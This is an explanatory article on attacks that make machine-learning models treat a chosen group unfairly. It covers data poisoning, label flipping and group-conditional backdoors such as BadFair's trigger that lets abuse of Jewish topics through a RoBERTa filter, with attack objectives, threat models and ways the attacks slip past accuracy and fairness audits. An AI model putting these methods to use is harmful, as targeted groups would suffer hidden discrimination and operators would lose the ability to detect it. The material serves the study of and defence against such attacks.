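# Attacks that make AI models treat a chosen group unfairly

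## What does it mean to make a model unfair on purpose?

Machine-learning models screen job applicants, score borrowers and remove abusive comments from websites. They learn from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote, and they sometimes serve one group of people worse than another. This is usually unintended, but someone with access to the examples, the finished model or the ratings that shape its answers can also cause it deliberately while keeping the model's overall scores good. Since about 2020, computer scientists have built such attacks in the laboratory to find out how well they work.

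### A filter that lets abuse through

In *BadFair*, Xue, Lou and Zheng (2024) built a comment filter that passes abuse aimed at one religion. They trained RoBERTa, a widely used language model, on a public collection of online comments to tell toxic ones from harmless ones. A version trained on unpoisoned data classified 89.3% of comments correctly, and its accuracy differed by 2.67 percentage points between comments about Jewish topics and the rest. They then poisoned 15% of the training data and trained the filter again. On ordinary comments, the new filter was 88.4% accurate, with a difference of 3.15 points, so an operator comparing the two versions would have little reason to worry.

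The change appeared only when a comment contained a particular short string of words. With that string, the filter classed 91.1% of comments about Jewish topics as harmless, compared with 21.8% of other comments, and the difference in accuracy rose to 45.5 points. A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. This is a group-conditional backdoor because the trigger mostly affects one group.

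Comments about Jewish topics were the target group, meaning the group the adversary wants the model to treat differently. The group gap is the difference between groups in some stated measure, here accuracy. Xue and colleagues caused the gap deliberately, so it counts as planted unfairness. Accidental bias is worse treatment of a group that arises unintentionally from data, labels or design. In *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination*, Barocas discusses Street Bump, a Boston app that detected potholes from the jolts to drivers' phones. Fewer people in poorer districts owned smartphones, so a city that sent out repair crews based on the app's reports would have neglected the streets there without anyone deciding to.

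A gap between groups is not enough to tell whether an attack or unintentional errors caused it. In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) give the example of annotators who repeatedly mislabel images of people with a certain skin colour. Those mistakes can do the same kind of damage as an attacker's false labels, and the same mathematics describes both. The difference in cause matters to a defender mainly because careless annotators do not choose their mistakes with a fairness test in mind.

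### Where an adversary can reach a model

Training data are the examples from which a model learns. In a comment filter, each example consists of a comment and a label, "toxic" or "harmless", which is the answer recorded as correct. Training adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its output, until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. Training does not check whether the labels are correct. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, described the consequence to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces federal law against job discrimination. If an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges, a computer that learns from those decisions may go on rejecting them.

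Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular job. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so many organisations download someone else's published model, along with whatever its weights contain, and fine-tune that.

Chatbots usually go through a further stage of training because most requests have no single right answer to use as a label. People or other models compare two or more answers to the same request and record which is better. These records are called preference data. Developers often use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Some methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the preference data.

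Each of these stages gives an adversary a way in:

- Data. The adversary adds or alters training examples to change what the model learns, which is data poisoning. If they change only the recorded answers, it is label flipping.
- Weights. The adversary fine-tunes or edits a model and passes it on to others, who take it for an ordinary one. This needs no access to anybody else's training data.
- Feedback. The adversary supplies or alters preference data, so that answers unfavourable to the target group get higher scores. The developer's own training then moves the chatbot towards such answers.

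Feedback is a kind of data, but it has its own entry because it often comes from ordinary users and may affect the model indirectly, through a reward model.

A threat model states who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can change. Xue and colleagues assumed an adversary who knows part of the dataset and can tamper with some of it, but knows nothing about the model's design and has no influence over the training process. This adversary is fairly weak, and plausible where platforms build filters from public datasets.

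### Measuring the gap

Fairness researchers compare groups in several ways, and the choice of comparison affects whether an attack is visible. Suppose a model shortlists job applicants. These invented counts cover 1,000 applicants, 100 of them in the target group.

| | Target group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 900 |
| Qualified | 50 | 450 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 30 | 405 |
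| Unqualified and shortlisted | 5 | 45 |

Ŷ = 1 means the model shortlists the applicant, Y = 1 means the applicant is qualified, and G is the applicant's group, either t (target) or o (everyone else).

Demographic parity requires the model to shortlist the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = t) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = o)

The model shortlists 35 of 100 applicants in the target group and 450 of 900 others, so the rates are 35% and 50% and the gap is 15 points. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) call equal rates statistical parity. They allow a tolerance, so parity holds "up to bias ε" if the two groups' distributions of outcomes are no more than ε apart. For a yes-or-no decision, that distance is the difference between the two rates.

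The disparate impact ratio divides the rates instead of subtracting them:

D = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = t) / P(Ŷ = 1 | G = o)

Here D is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. The model fails what Solans and colleagues describe as the EEOC's four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 indicates too large a disparity. The rule may lose its official standing. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the commission had sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring, probably the ones that contain the rule. The ratio would still be usable as a measure if the rule were rescinded.

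Neither of these takes account of who is qualified. Equal opportunity does, by requiring that qualified people have the same chance in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = t) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = o)

In *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020) measure unfairness as the absolute difference between the two groups' rates. In the example, the model shortlists 30 of 50 qualified applicants in the target group (60%) and 405 of 450 others (90%), a gap of 30 percentage points.

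The false negative rate is the same information turned round, the share of qualified people whom the model rejects:

FNR(g) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = g)

The false negative rate is 40% for the target group and 10% for everyone else. In a comment filter, where "positive" means toxic, this rate is the share of toxic comments that get through. In a medical test, it is the share of sick patients the test misses.

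The accuracy gap is |Acc(t) − Acc(o)|, where accuracy counts every correct decision, including rejections. The model decides correctly on 75 of the 100 applicants in the target group (30 shortlisted and 45 rejected) and on 810 of the 900 others. Its accuracy is therefore 75% for the target group and 90% for the others, a gap of 15 points. Xue and colleagues use this measure for their filter. It is convenient, but it doesn't show which kind of error the model makes. A filter that let abuse of a group through could have the same accuracy gap as one that deleted the group's own harmless comments.

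The measures can also disagree. If the model shortlists 20 unqualified applicants from the target group instead of 5, and nothing else changes, the group's shortlisting rate rises to 50%, demographic parity holds exactly and the disparate impact ratio is 1.0. Yet the model still rejects 40% of the group's qualified applicants, and its accuracy for the group drops to 60%. Dwork and colleagues foresaw a malicious version of this, which they called a self-fulfilling prophecy, where a firm deliberately picks the wrong members of a group to build up a bad record for that group and justify future discrimination. They also pointed out that parity for a group does not imply parity for its subsets, and that someone can exploit this.

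### Two aims that pull against each other

An adversary who wants planted unfairness to survive has to achieve two things at once. One is a large gap for the target group. The other is little change in the overall scores, since a visible drop would send the operator looking for a fault. If A₀ is the honest model's overall accuracy and A the attacked model's, the task is to

maximise the group gap, subject to A₀ − A ≤ δ,

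where δ is the loss that the operator would overlook.

Part of the conflict is arithmetic. If the target group makes up a share w of the people tested, overall accuracy is

A = w · Acc(t) + (1 − w) · Acc(o).

In the shortlisting example, w is 0.1 and overall accuracy is 88.5%. It would be 90% if the target group received the same 90% accuracy as everyone else, so a gap of 15 points lowers overall accuracy by only 1.5 points. If the target group were half the population, the same gap would lower it by 7.5 points. An adversary therefore sacrifices less overall accuracy by targeting a smaller group.

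The rest of the conflict comes from training. A model has to learn both what toxic language looks like and for whom to ignore it, and Xue and colleagues say this is why earlier fairness attacks often lowered accuracy by more than ten points. On the same comments, they tested one of those attacks, which used no trigger and flipped the target group's labels. The gap reached 75.8 points, but overall accuracy fell from 89.3% to 71.2%, so a routine accuracy test would have caught it. They also tested a conventional backdoor that ignored groups. Accuracy held at 88.7%, but with the trigger present the attack succeeded on 98.1% of the target group's comments and 97.9% of the others, which left a gap of only 0.42 points because the filter failed almost equally for everyone.

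The group-conditional backdoor reduces the conflict but does not remove it. The backdoor limits the damage to inputs that contain the trigger, which an ordinary test set lacks. However, its 45.5-point gap is well below the 75.8 points that crude label flipping achieved, and it harms the target group only when somebody supplies the trigger.

Some adversaries will not care about staying hidden. Mehrabi and colleagues give their attacker an objective with two parts to be made as large as possible,

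L = ℓ_acc + λ · ℓ_fairness,

where the first part measures the model's errors, the second measures how closely its decisions follow group membership, and λ sets the balance. An attacker who wants to discredit a public agency's model might be happy to damage both.

### From masked prejudice to poisoned data

Researchers worried that prejudice could hide behind an algorithm before any of these attacks existed. Dwork and colleagues ended their paper with a "Catalog of Evils". In one entry, a firm never tests for membership of a group but tests for something practically equivalent, such as a pattern in people's browsing history. In another, which they named reverse tokenism, a bank turns down one excellent applicant from outside the group so that it can point to that person whenever somebody alleges discrimination. They called the firm that wants people classified the vendor, and wrote of their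 "fundamental skepticism regarding the vendor". They therefore proposed that the vendor may state its preferences but a trusted data owner does the classifying, under the constraint that people who are similar for the task at hand receive similar treatment. This is a strong safeguard against a prejudiced vendor but a much weaker one against somebody who has tampered with the data owner's records, because the tampering deceives the party that the safeguard relies on.

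Barocas and Selbst called deliberate discrimination through data mining "masking." In their testimony, they described employers who use data mining to find reliable but non-obvious proxies for characteristics the law forbids them to consider, then hire based on those proxies. They accepted that this was technically possible but thought it deserved less attention than unintentional discrimination. They argued that employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer has little to gain from a complex and costly disguise. Their longer article, *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014), also treats discrimination by algorithm as almost always unintentional.

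That argument is persuasive when applied to employers, and it may well be right about how often each kind of discrimination occurs. But it assumes that the prejudiced person also makes the decisions. An outsider who poisons a dataset has no hiring powers to abuse openly and can only get the outcome by corrupting the model, so the comparison with easier, cruder methods does not apply. The firm that trains on the poisoned data can sincerely want to be fair.

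Solans and colleagues observed in 2020 that most methods for making models fair assume "benevolence" in the developer, meaning that the developer is trying to reduce discrimination. They asked what happens when a malicious person can interfere. For example, the developer of a tool that predicts reoffending could sample the training data in a way that biases it against a group. A minority of ill-intentioned respondents to an online survey could do something similar to a model that learns from the answers.

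## How can poisoned training data turn a classifier against one group?

An attacker who poisons training data doesn't control how the developer trains the model, so they have to work out in advance how each poisoned example will affect the result. Solans and colleagues wrote this as two optimisation problems, one inside the other, and several later attacks on fairness have the same structure.

### One problem inside another

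The inner problem is the developer's. Call the honest training data D, the poisoned examples P and the model's weights θ. The developer looks for the weights that fit all the data best:

θ* = the θ that minimises L_train(D ∪ P, θ)

L_train is the training loss, which grows as the model makes more and worse mistakes on the training data. The developer doesn't know which examples belong to P.

The outer problem is the attacker's. The attacker keeps a separate set of honest examples and chooses P so that the developer's fitted model scores as high as possible on this sum:

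L_attack = Σ ℓ(x, 1) over the target group + λ · Σ ℓ(x, 0) over everyone else

The penalty ℓ(x, y) is large when the model's decision about a person with details x is far from y, where 1 means a favourable decision and 0 an unfavourable one. The sum uses made-up labels instead of people's true ones. Every member of the target group is labelled 1, so that group's part of the sum grows whenever the model rejects one of them, qualified or not. Everyone else is labelled 0, so their part grows whenever the model accepts one of them. The weight λ is the size of the target group divided by the size of the rest, which stops the larger group from dominating. A high total therefore means the model is rejecting the target group and accepting everyone else.

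The attacker wants a low disparate impact ratio. But that ratio changes only when someone moves between acceptance and rejection, so it can't be used to work out how to adjust a poisoned example that is nearly good enough. The sum changes smoothly, so an attacker can calculate how a small change to one example would alter the fitted model, make the change and repeat. Solans and colleagues say the attack largely preserves accuracy, though nothing in the formula rewards it. Any accuracy that remains comes from the developer's own training, which still fits the model to the unpoisoned examples.

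Solans and colleagues first tried the attack on artificial datasets of 2,000 invented people. It increased unfairness in all of them, and by more where the groups already differed more. The gap widened even though the disadvantaged group's false negative rate fell, because the model began to approve unqualified members of the other group, and this had a larger effect.

They then used COMPAS, a dataset from the news organisation ProPublica that fairness researchers often use. It covers 6,167 people in Broward County, Florida, and records whether the police rearrested each of them within two years. Here the attack raised both the disadvantaged group's false negative rate and the other group's false positive rate. Unfairness rose with the amount of poison, while accuracy fell less. This held both for an attacker who knew the model and its training data and for one who had only similar data and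 practised on a substitute model. With the substitute, however, the results became erratic once poison passed about 20%, and accuracy sometimes fell far enough for an operator to notice.

In two further tests on COMPAS, Solans and colleagues examined a generic poisoning attack and whether their own attack worked on other models. The generic attack, designed only to lower accuracy, barely changed fairness, so damaging a model doesn't necessarily create a large gap between groups. Their own poison was prepared against logistic regression, a simple model that draws one straight boundary between accepted and rejected people. It also worked well against other models with smooth boundaries, but had limited effect on decision trees, which sort people through a series of yes-or-no questions, and random forests, which combine many such trees. Neither relies on a single boundary that the poison can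 tilt, which probably explains the limited effect. The results are presented as graphs, and each point in the test across models averages only five runs, so the direction of the effects is clearer than their size.

### Tying the decision to the group

Mehrabi and colleagues changed what the attacker maximises. The fairness part of their objective is a covariance, a measure of how far two things rise and fall together:

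ℓ_fairness = (1/N) · Σ (zᵢ − z̄) · d(xᵢ)

For each of N people, zᵢ is 1 if the person belongs to the advantaged group and 0 otherwise, and z̄ is the average of zᵢ. The term d(xᵢ) is the person's distance from the model's decision boundary, positive on the accepting side and negative on the rejecting side. The sum grows when the model confidently accepts an advantaged person or confidently rejects a disadvantaged one. Other researchers had proposed using the same quantity to make models fairer, by keeping it close to zero.

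The other method, the anchoring attack, places poisoned examples near real people in the data instead of maximising a formula. The attacker picks a person from the disadvantaged group with a good recorded outcome, then adds examples that closely resemble that person and share the same group but have a bad outcome. The attacker also adds advantaged examples with good outcomes near advantaged people with bad ones. When the developer fits the model, the boundary shifts around the chosen people, which also changes the predictions for others like them. One version picks its targets at random, and another picks people with many near neighbours to try to affect more people at once. Anchoring runs much faster than the covariance attack, but the attacker can't directly control how much it reduces accuracy.

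Mehrabi and colleagues tested both methods on COMPAS, a German dataset of good and bad credit risks, and a survey used to predict whether someone has ever taken cocaine. They grouped people by gender in all three and measured the gaps in demographic parity and equal opportunity. The covariance attack damaged fairness most. Anchoring damaged it more than the objective of Solans and colleagues in most cases. However, Mehrabi and colleagues ran that objective through their own optimiser, so this compares the formulas and not the complete attacks. An attack aimed only at accuracy again reduced accuracy greatly but had little effect on fairness.

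The amount of poisoned data was large, ranging from a tenth of the honest data to an equal amount. At the upper end, the attacker has written half the training set, which is hard to imagine for a bank's loan records but easier for an open survey.

Neither the covariance attack nor the one by Solans and colleagues can directly target a decision tree, because both need a model whose output changes smoothly. Chan and Tong (2025) removed that requirement in *Adversarial Bias*. They start from the most unfair classifier possible, which accepts everyone in the advantaged group and rejects everyone else. Every gap defined in terms of acceptance rates is then 100 percentage points. Their attack pushes a model towards this extreme by adding training records labelled by this rule. It takes the personal details for these records from real people for whom a stand-in model does not yet follow the rule,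 and it uses the stand-in to decide which group needs more poisoned records next.

For one simple kind of model they proved that such poison must eventually work. A naive Bayes classifier gives each possible answer y a score and picks the higher:

score(y) = P(Y = y) · P(G = g | Y = y) · Π P(xᵢ | Y = y)

The classifier scores each possible answer by multiplying three factors: how common the answer is, how common the person's group g is among people with that answer, and how common each of the person's other details is among them. Suppose the advantaged group and the favourable answer are coded as 1, and the other group and the unfavourable answer as 0. The attacker adds records whose answer equals their group, keeping both answers equally common and the other details unrelated to the answer. In the ratio score(g) / score(1 − g), the part for the answers is then 1, and the part for the other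 details approaches 1. The part for the groups grows without limit, because almost everybody with answer 1 now belongs to group 1 and almost nobody with answer 0 does. Group membership therefore eventually decides every case. The proof allows the attacker unlimited poison, so it shows that the weakness exists, but not that a small amount of poison is enough to exploit it.

The table shows experimental results on COMPAS, as changes in percentage points, after an attacker has added as many poisoned records as there were honest ones. The gap is the equalised odds difference, which is the difference between the groups in true positive rate or in false positive rate, whichever is larger. For anchoring, the attacker used the random version and kept the most unfair of 100 attempts.

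| Model | Anchoring: accuracy | Anchoring: gap | Chan and Tong: accuracy | Chan and Tong: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | −6.5 | +37.3 | −41.9 | +77.5 |
| Logistic regression | −13.4 | +66.5 | −28.1 | +77.0 |
| Decision tree | −1.7 | −3.6 | −30.6 | +77.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | −5.5 | +5.3 | −4.4 | +15.9 |

The new attack works better than anchoring on decision trees, which anchoring left slightly fairer than before. It also works better on nearest neighbours, a method that copies the answers of the most similar people on record, where it opened a wider gap with less loss of accuracy. The case for it is weaker on logistic regression, where it widens the gap by about 10 points more than anchoring but lowers accuracy by about 15 points more.

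With this much poisoned data, accuracy fell by between 4 and 42 points across Chan and Tong's twelve combinations of dataset and model. They describe the effect on accuracy as comparable to that of earlier attacks or only slightly worse, but this understates the damage, since most operators would reject a model that had lost 30 points. The loss follows from the attack's goal, because a model that decided purely by gender would be right only about 51% of the time on COMPAS, based on the group sizes and outcomes they report. Smaller amounts of poisoned data do less harm to both fairness and accuracy, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to stop well short of this extreme.

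### Models trained to be fair

A developer might hope that training the model under a fairness rule would block all this. Van, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, attacked developers who do exactly that. The inner problem gains a condition: minimise the training loss, but only among models whose group gap is at most δ. The attacker maximises a weighted sum,

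α · (accuracy loss) + (1 − α) · γ · (group gap),

where γ puts the two quantities on the same scale and α sets the balance. At α = 1 the attacker cares only about accuracy and at α = 0 only about fairness.

They tried three ways of poisoning the data: flipping labels, altering people's details, and only choosing which records to add from an additional pool, without changing any labels or details. The results below are for COMPAS, with a training method that limits the equalised odds gap to 5 points.

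| Training data | Accuracy | Group gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 94.8% | 8.2 |
| Chosen records, α = 0 | 80.2% | 18.5 |
| Flipped labels, α = 0 | 80.5% | 18.4 |
| Altered details, α = 0 | 89.7% | 20.7 |
| Chosen records, α = 1 | 79.6% | 6.1 |

All three attacks aimed at fairness more than doubled the gap, despite the developer's fairness rule. The formula for the developer's problem measures the gap on the training data, including the poison, so a model can satisfy the rule there and break it on real people. Even the model trained without poison exceeded the 5-point limit on the test data, and the poison pushed the gap much further above it.

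The attack that only chose records added nothing false. Checking each added record against its source would find no error, yet the selection as a whole is harmful. The attack also lowered accuracy by nearly 15 points. When Van and colleagues aimed the same method purely at accuracy, the gap shrank below that of the unpoisoned model, so an attack on accuracy can make a model look fairer.

### Attacks on narrow groups

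All these attacks divide people into two broad groups, usually men and women. A real adversary may care about far fewer people, such as the older residents of one district or the speakers of one language. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, built a framework for this. The attacker first chooses a filter F, a rule that returns 1 for members of the target group and 0 for everybody else. Two numbers then measure success:

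target damage = (attacked model's error rate − honest model's error rate), among people with F = 1

collateral damage = (attacked model's error rate − honest model's error rate), among people with F = 0

Both come from people who were not in the training data, because the attacker aims to harm the group in general rather than a list of known individuals. Unlike Xue and colleagues' comment filter, the model fails on ordinary members of the group without a trigger.

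The assumed attacker is weaker than in most of the work above. They can add training examples but can't change existing ones, and they haven't seen the training data or the model's weights, only similar data from elsewhere. The basic attack adds examples from the target group with the wrong label. Jagielski and colleagues measure the dose relative to the group's size, so a dose of 1 means as many poisoned examples as the group has clean ones. If the group is small, those poisoned examples can be a tiny share of the whole dataset.

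An attacker can define the target group by recorded characteristics such as race, gender and education. In a test where a small neural network used census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, a dose of 2 cut accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school from 91.4% to 76.7%. An attacker can also use a clustering program to find sets of people whom a model represents similarly, even if those sets have no name. These clusters were usually easier to attack. In the census data, error rose by an average of 36.7 percentage points for the five worst-hit clusters and 19.5 points for the five worst-hit groups defined by recorded characteristics.

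The framework also worked on images. In a gender classifier trained on 7,000 photographs of faces, 29 poisoned images raised one cluster's error rate by 50 points. In the same collection of faces, accuracy for people over 60 recorded as Latino or Middle Eastern dropped from 100% to 60%. That model received only pixels, not age or ethnicity, so it had evidently picked up those characteristics from the images. Average collateral damage for the worst-hit clusters was mostly below 1.5 points, with a maximum of 2.9.

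These are the most striking cases out of many, and some are based on very few people. The 40-point drop for the over-60s was the same at doses of 0.5, 1 and 2, which suggests that the test set included only a few of them. Accuracy was much harder to reduce for many other groups, and it didn't fall to zero for any group, even at a dose of 2. Jagielski and colleagues also proved that, for an idealised learner that treats each group as a unit, some attacks of this kind have no purely algorithmic defence.

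### Why some groups and some models are easier to poison

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, studied why some groups are easier to target than others. They tested attacks stronger than plain label flipping against linear models, targeting thousands of groups. They measured the difficulty of attacking each group as the smallest number of poisoned examples that made the model misclassify at least half of the group, divided by the size of the clean dataset. In artificial data where a straight line separated the two classes well, example attacks needed from about 5% to almost 36%. Where the classes overlapped, nearly every group was easy to attack.

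A quantity called the model loss difference predicted how hard a group was to attack, while the group's size and the accuracy on it of a model trained on clean data did not. To calculate it, one finds the best model that gets at least half the group wrong and measures how much worse it fits the clean data than the model trained on that data does. When the difference is small, the attack is easy, because a model can misclassify the group with little effect on anyone else. The attack is harder when the group is similar to other people whom the model classifies correctly, because their examples counteract attempts to move the decision boundary.

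The same measure worked for the 2,736 groups attacked in the census data, but it doesn't translate into a description that an auditor could use. Among women in clerical jobs, the attack needed poison equal to 2% of the dataset (about 310 records) for those listed as "unmarried" and 7% (about 1,100) for those listed as "not in family". The two groups were similar in size, and a model trained without the poison classified both perfectly. Groups tended to be easier to flip when a larger share of the people matching their description had the opposite label, but difficulty varied widely even among groups with nearly the same share.

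Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) examines how poisoning affects them as they grow. The researchers argue that a model with few weights has to treat similar people alike, so correctly labelled examples of people similar to a group limit how far false labels can shift the model's decisions about that group. A model with many weights can memorise a small group's examples and learn a separate rule for it. If most of that group's labels are false, the model learns a false rule.

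They ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on census data, online comments and photographs of celebrities. At a dose of 2, which in their set-up means flipping two thirds of the group's labels, average target damage was higher in the largest models than in the smallest by 89% on the census data, 45% on the comments and 22% on the photographs. At a dose of 1, the differences were 82%, 27% and zero. Jagielski and colleagues had found a similar pattern, in which larger image models were usually damaged more.

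The effect of model size depended heavily on the size of the group. Poisoning a group of 314 harmless comments that mention Buddhism lowered accuracy on that group by 2 points in the smallest language model and by 82 in a larger one. For big groups, the damage was almost equal across all models. The smallest groups were barely affected, with average damage of 4 points in the comments and 9 in the photographs, apparently because the models never learned a rule for the group as a whole. Harming a smaller group lowers overall accuracy less, as described earlier, but this advantage is limited because this kind of attack stops working below a certain group size.

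The largest language models in these experiments are small by current standards, and Gupta and colleagues compared only three or four sizes of each kind of neural network they used for comments and photographs. The trend may continue in larger models, but their data are not enough to tell. The amount of poisoned data also matters, because an attacker who can relabel two thirds of a group's examples has a lot of access, even if the group has only a few hundred.

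### Missed pneumonia in chest X-rays

The fullest study of a single application comes from radiology. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) poisoned a model that detects signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 26,684 images from a public competition, about 18,500 of them for training. For patients in one group, they switched a share of the "pneumonia" labels to "no finding" and left the images unchanged. A model trained on such labels will tend to miss the disease in that group, which doctors call underdiagnosis.

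They repeated this for 17 groups: men and women, five age bands, and the ten combinations of sex and age. For each group they switched 0, 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the positive labels, training five models at each rate on different divisions of the data. The test images kept their correct labels. They mainly measured the false negative rate.

To compare groups, Kulkarni and colleagues devised a vulnerability score, ν. At each flip rate r they took the group's false negative rate minus the rate for all patients, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the differences:

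difference ≈ 1 / (1 + e^−(a + ν·r))

The number a sets the curve's starting height, and ν sets how steeply it climbs. A positive ν means the group falls further behind the average as the attacker flips more labels, and a negative ν means it pulls ahead. The score has no natural unit, so a score of 4 doesn't mean twice as much harm as a score of 2.

They also tested the poisoned models on two outside collections, CheXpert with 191,023 usable images and MIMIC-CXR with 230,711. Each row below shows a group's score when that group was the target.

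| Target group | Original collection | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 3.91 | 3.18 | 3.12 |
| Men | 3.59 | 3.10 | 3.40 |
| Ages 0 to 20 | 3.85 | −0.87 | −0.08 |
| Ages 20 to 40 | 3.11 | 2.03 | 1.48 |
| Ages 40 to 60 | 0.94 | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| Ages 60 to 80 | 2.54 | 2.45 | 2.41 |

The table omits patients over 80. Kulkarni and colleagues excluded them because the training set had only about 224 of their images and the test set had 50, too few for a reliable result. Excluding this group and its male and female subgroups leaves 14 of the 17 groups with usable evidence.

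For most groups, the harm carried over to the outside collections, so a hospital that adopted a poisoned model could harm the same groups among its own patients. The exception was the youngest group, because the outside collections contain no children. A hospital that tested the model poisoned against that group on either collection would have found nothing wrong and could still have used it on children.

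The attack was precise for broad groups but less so for narrow ones. When it targeted women, men's results improved relative to the average. But poisoning the labels of patients aged 60 to 80 also harmed those aged 40 to 60, whose score was 1.74. When the targets were girls and young women up to 20, the attack harmed boys and young men of the same age instead. The males scored 1.99 and the females −0.18. The training set had only about 433 images of the intended targets, so the model seems to have learned something false about young patients in general and applied it mainly to the males.

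Women scored higher than men on the main model, but men scored higher on two other network designs, by 4.31 to 3.70 on one and 5.48 to 3.46 on the other. The finding that women are more vulnerable therefore applies only to the main model. The age pattern is more consistent, since the youngest group scored highest and the 40-to-60 group lowest on all three designs.

Whether small groups are more vulnerable depends on how vulnerability is defined, which may also explain some of the disagreement between the studies above. Kulkarni and colleagues found no clear link between vulnerability and group size with the score they adopted, but smaller groups were far more vulnerable under another score they considered. Rose and colleagues measured poison as a share of the whole dataset and found no link either. Gupta and colleagues scaled the amount of poison to the group's size and found that larger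 groups usually suffered more.

The title of the X-ray paper calls the attacks "undetectable", but only in the sense that overall performance showed no statistically significant change. Switching 75% of women's positive labels significantly raised the false negative rate for women, and anyone who calculated that rate would have seen the increase. With only five models per setting, a significance test could also have missed a modest change in overall performance.

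At that flip rate, the AUROC, a measure radiology researchers often report, did not show the harm even within the group, because it did not change significantly for women. The AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. If a model lowers all women's scores by a similar amount, the order stays the same, but more sick women fall below the threshold for reporting pneumonia.

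Comparing groups could also mislead. The unpoisoned model had a lower false negative rate for patients under 20 than for patients overall. After the attack switched half of the group's positive labels, the group's rate was still 4 points below the overall rate, and at 75% it was 5 points above. An auditor who looked only for groups doing worse than average would have passed the model when half the labels were switched. To catch the poisoning at that point, the auditor would have needed the group's rate from before the attack.

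## How can a model that tests as fair discriminate when a trigger appears?

An attacker who flips one group's pneumonia labels makes the model worse for that group on every image, so an auditor can find the damage by comparing the right groups. The same comparison won't reveal a backdoor unless the test data happen to contain the trigger.

### Why most backdoors are even-handed

Most backdoors have nothing to do with groups. The attacker wants correct answers when the trigger is absent and one fixed answer, y*, when it is present. Luo and Shu (2026), in *Anchoring Bias*, write this as a loss with two terms, which training makes as small as possible:

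L_ordinary = ℓ(x → y) + ℓ(x with trigger → y*)

Here ℓ(x → y) is the average penalty for failing to give the correct answer y to an input x. The other term penalises any answer except y* when the trigger is present. Neither term refers to a group. The simplest rule that keeps both terms small is to answer y* whenever the trigger appears, and the model applies that rule to everyone.

If the trigger always works, the model's accuracy on triggered inputs from group g is just the share of those inputs for which y* happens to be right:

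Acc(g, with trigger) = P(Y = y* | G = g)

Suppose the attacker's answer, y*, is "harmless" and half of each group's comments really are harmless. Accuracy then falls to 50% for both groups, and the gap is zero. Xue, Lou and Zheng got a similar result when they tried an ordinary backdoor on their comment filter, with a gap of 0.42 points when the trigger was present. *TrojFair* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) reports the same for a model that estimates age from photographs of faces. An ordinary backdoor made the model give the attacker's answer for 99.9% of women and 99.7% of men, and the gap in accuracy between the two groups was 0.95 points, compared with 0.96 for the unpoisoned model.

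The formula also shows when an ordinary backdoor would treat groups unequally. If 40% of comments about one religion were toxic and 10% of comments about another were, a backdoor that marked every comment as non-toxic would be right 60% of the time for the first religion and 90% for the second. That is a gap of 30 points, even though the attacker targeted neither group. The near-zero results therefore depend partly on the test groups having similar mixes of correct answers.

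### What a group-conditional backdoor has to learn

To aim at one group, the attacker splits the triggered term in two. In the notation above, Luo and Shu's objective becomes:

L_group = ℓ(x → y), over everyone
 + ℓ(x with trigger → y), over the other groups
 + ℓ(x with trigger → y*), over the target group

The top line keeps the model accurate and about as fair as before on ordinary inputs. The middle line makes the trigger harmless to everyone outside the target group, and the bottom line makes the trigger cause wrong answers for the people inside it. Xue et al. and Zheng et al. had already stated the same three aims as quantities to maximise, called utility, discrimination and effectiveness.

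The middle line separates this attack from an ordinary backdoor. Xue and colleagues trained the comment filter with the trigger only in the target group's examples, but the filter also misbehaved for other groups. It passed 97.6% of triggered comments about Jewish topics and 97.4% of the others, for a gap of 1.5 points. The rule "trigger means harmless" fits such training data just as well as "trigger plus this topic means harmless", and it needs one clue instead of two.

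Once the training data also penalised the simpler rule, the share for other comments fell to 24.4% and the gap rose to 25.6 points. But the attack also weakened on its real target, where the share fell to 79.5%. Adjusting the trigger recovered most of this loss and produced the 45.5-point gap, though the backdoor was still not fully confined to the target group.

The model detects the group from the input itself, such as from the topic of a comment or the colour of a patient's skin, so it needs no column that records anyone's group. The method therefore suits text and images, where most earlier attacks on fairness are hard to apply because they were designed for tables of personal records.

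### From Un-Fair Trojan to BadFair

In 2022, Furth, Khreishah and colleagues published *Un-Fair Trojan*, the first backdoor attack on fairness. It targeted federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server combines the results into one shared model. The attack raised the demographic parity gap by up to 30% without a significant loss of accuracy. However, Zheng and colleagues point out that the attacker has to be able to replace the shared model, a demanding requirement, and that the effect on image recognition was limited, at less than 27% for age groups.

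Liang, Cheng and colleagues proposed FABLE, an attack on filters for abusive language, in *Beyond Detection* (2023). The attacker takes harmless posts associated with a minority, adds a trigger and relabels them as abusive, so that the filter learns to remove such posts. This is the opposite of the comment filter that lets abuse through. In their expanded version, *FABLE* (2025), the imagined attacker is a spy whom one social media company has placed inside a rival. The spy wants the rival's moderation to be both unfair and bad, so has little reason to protect its accuracy.

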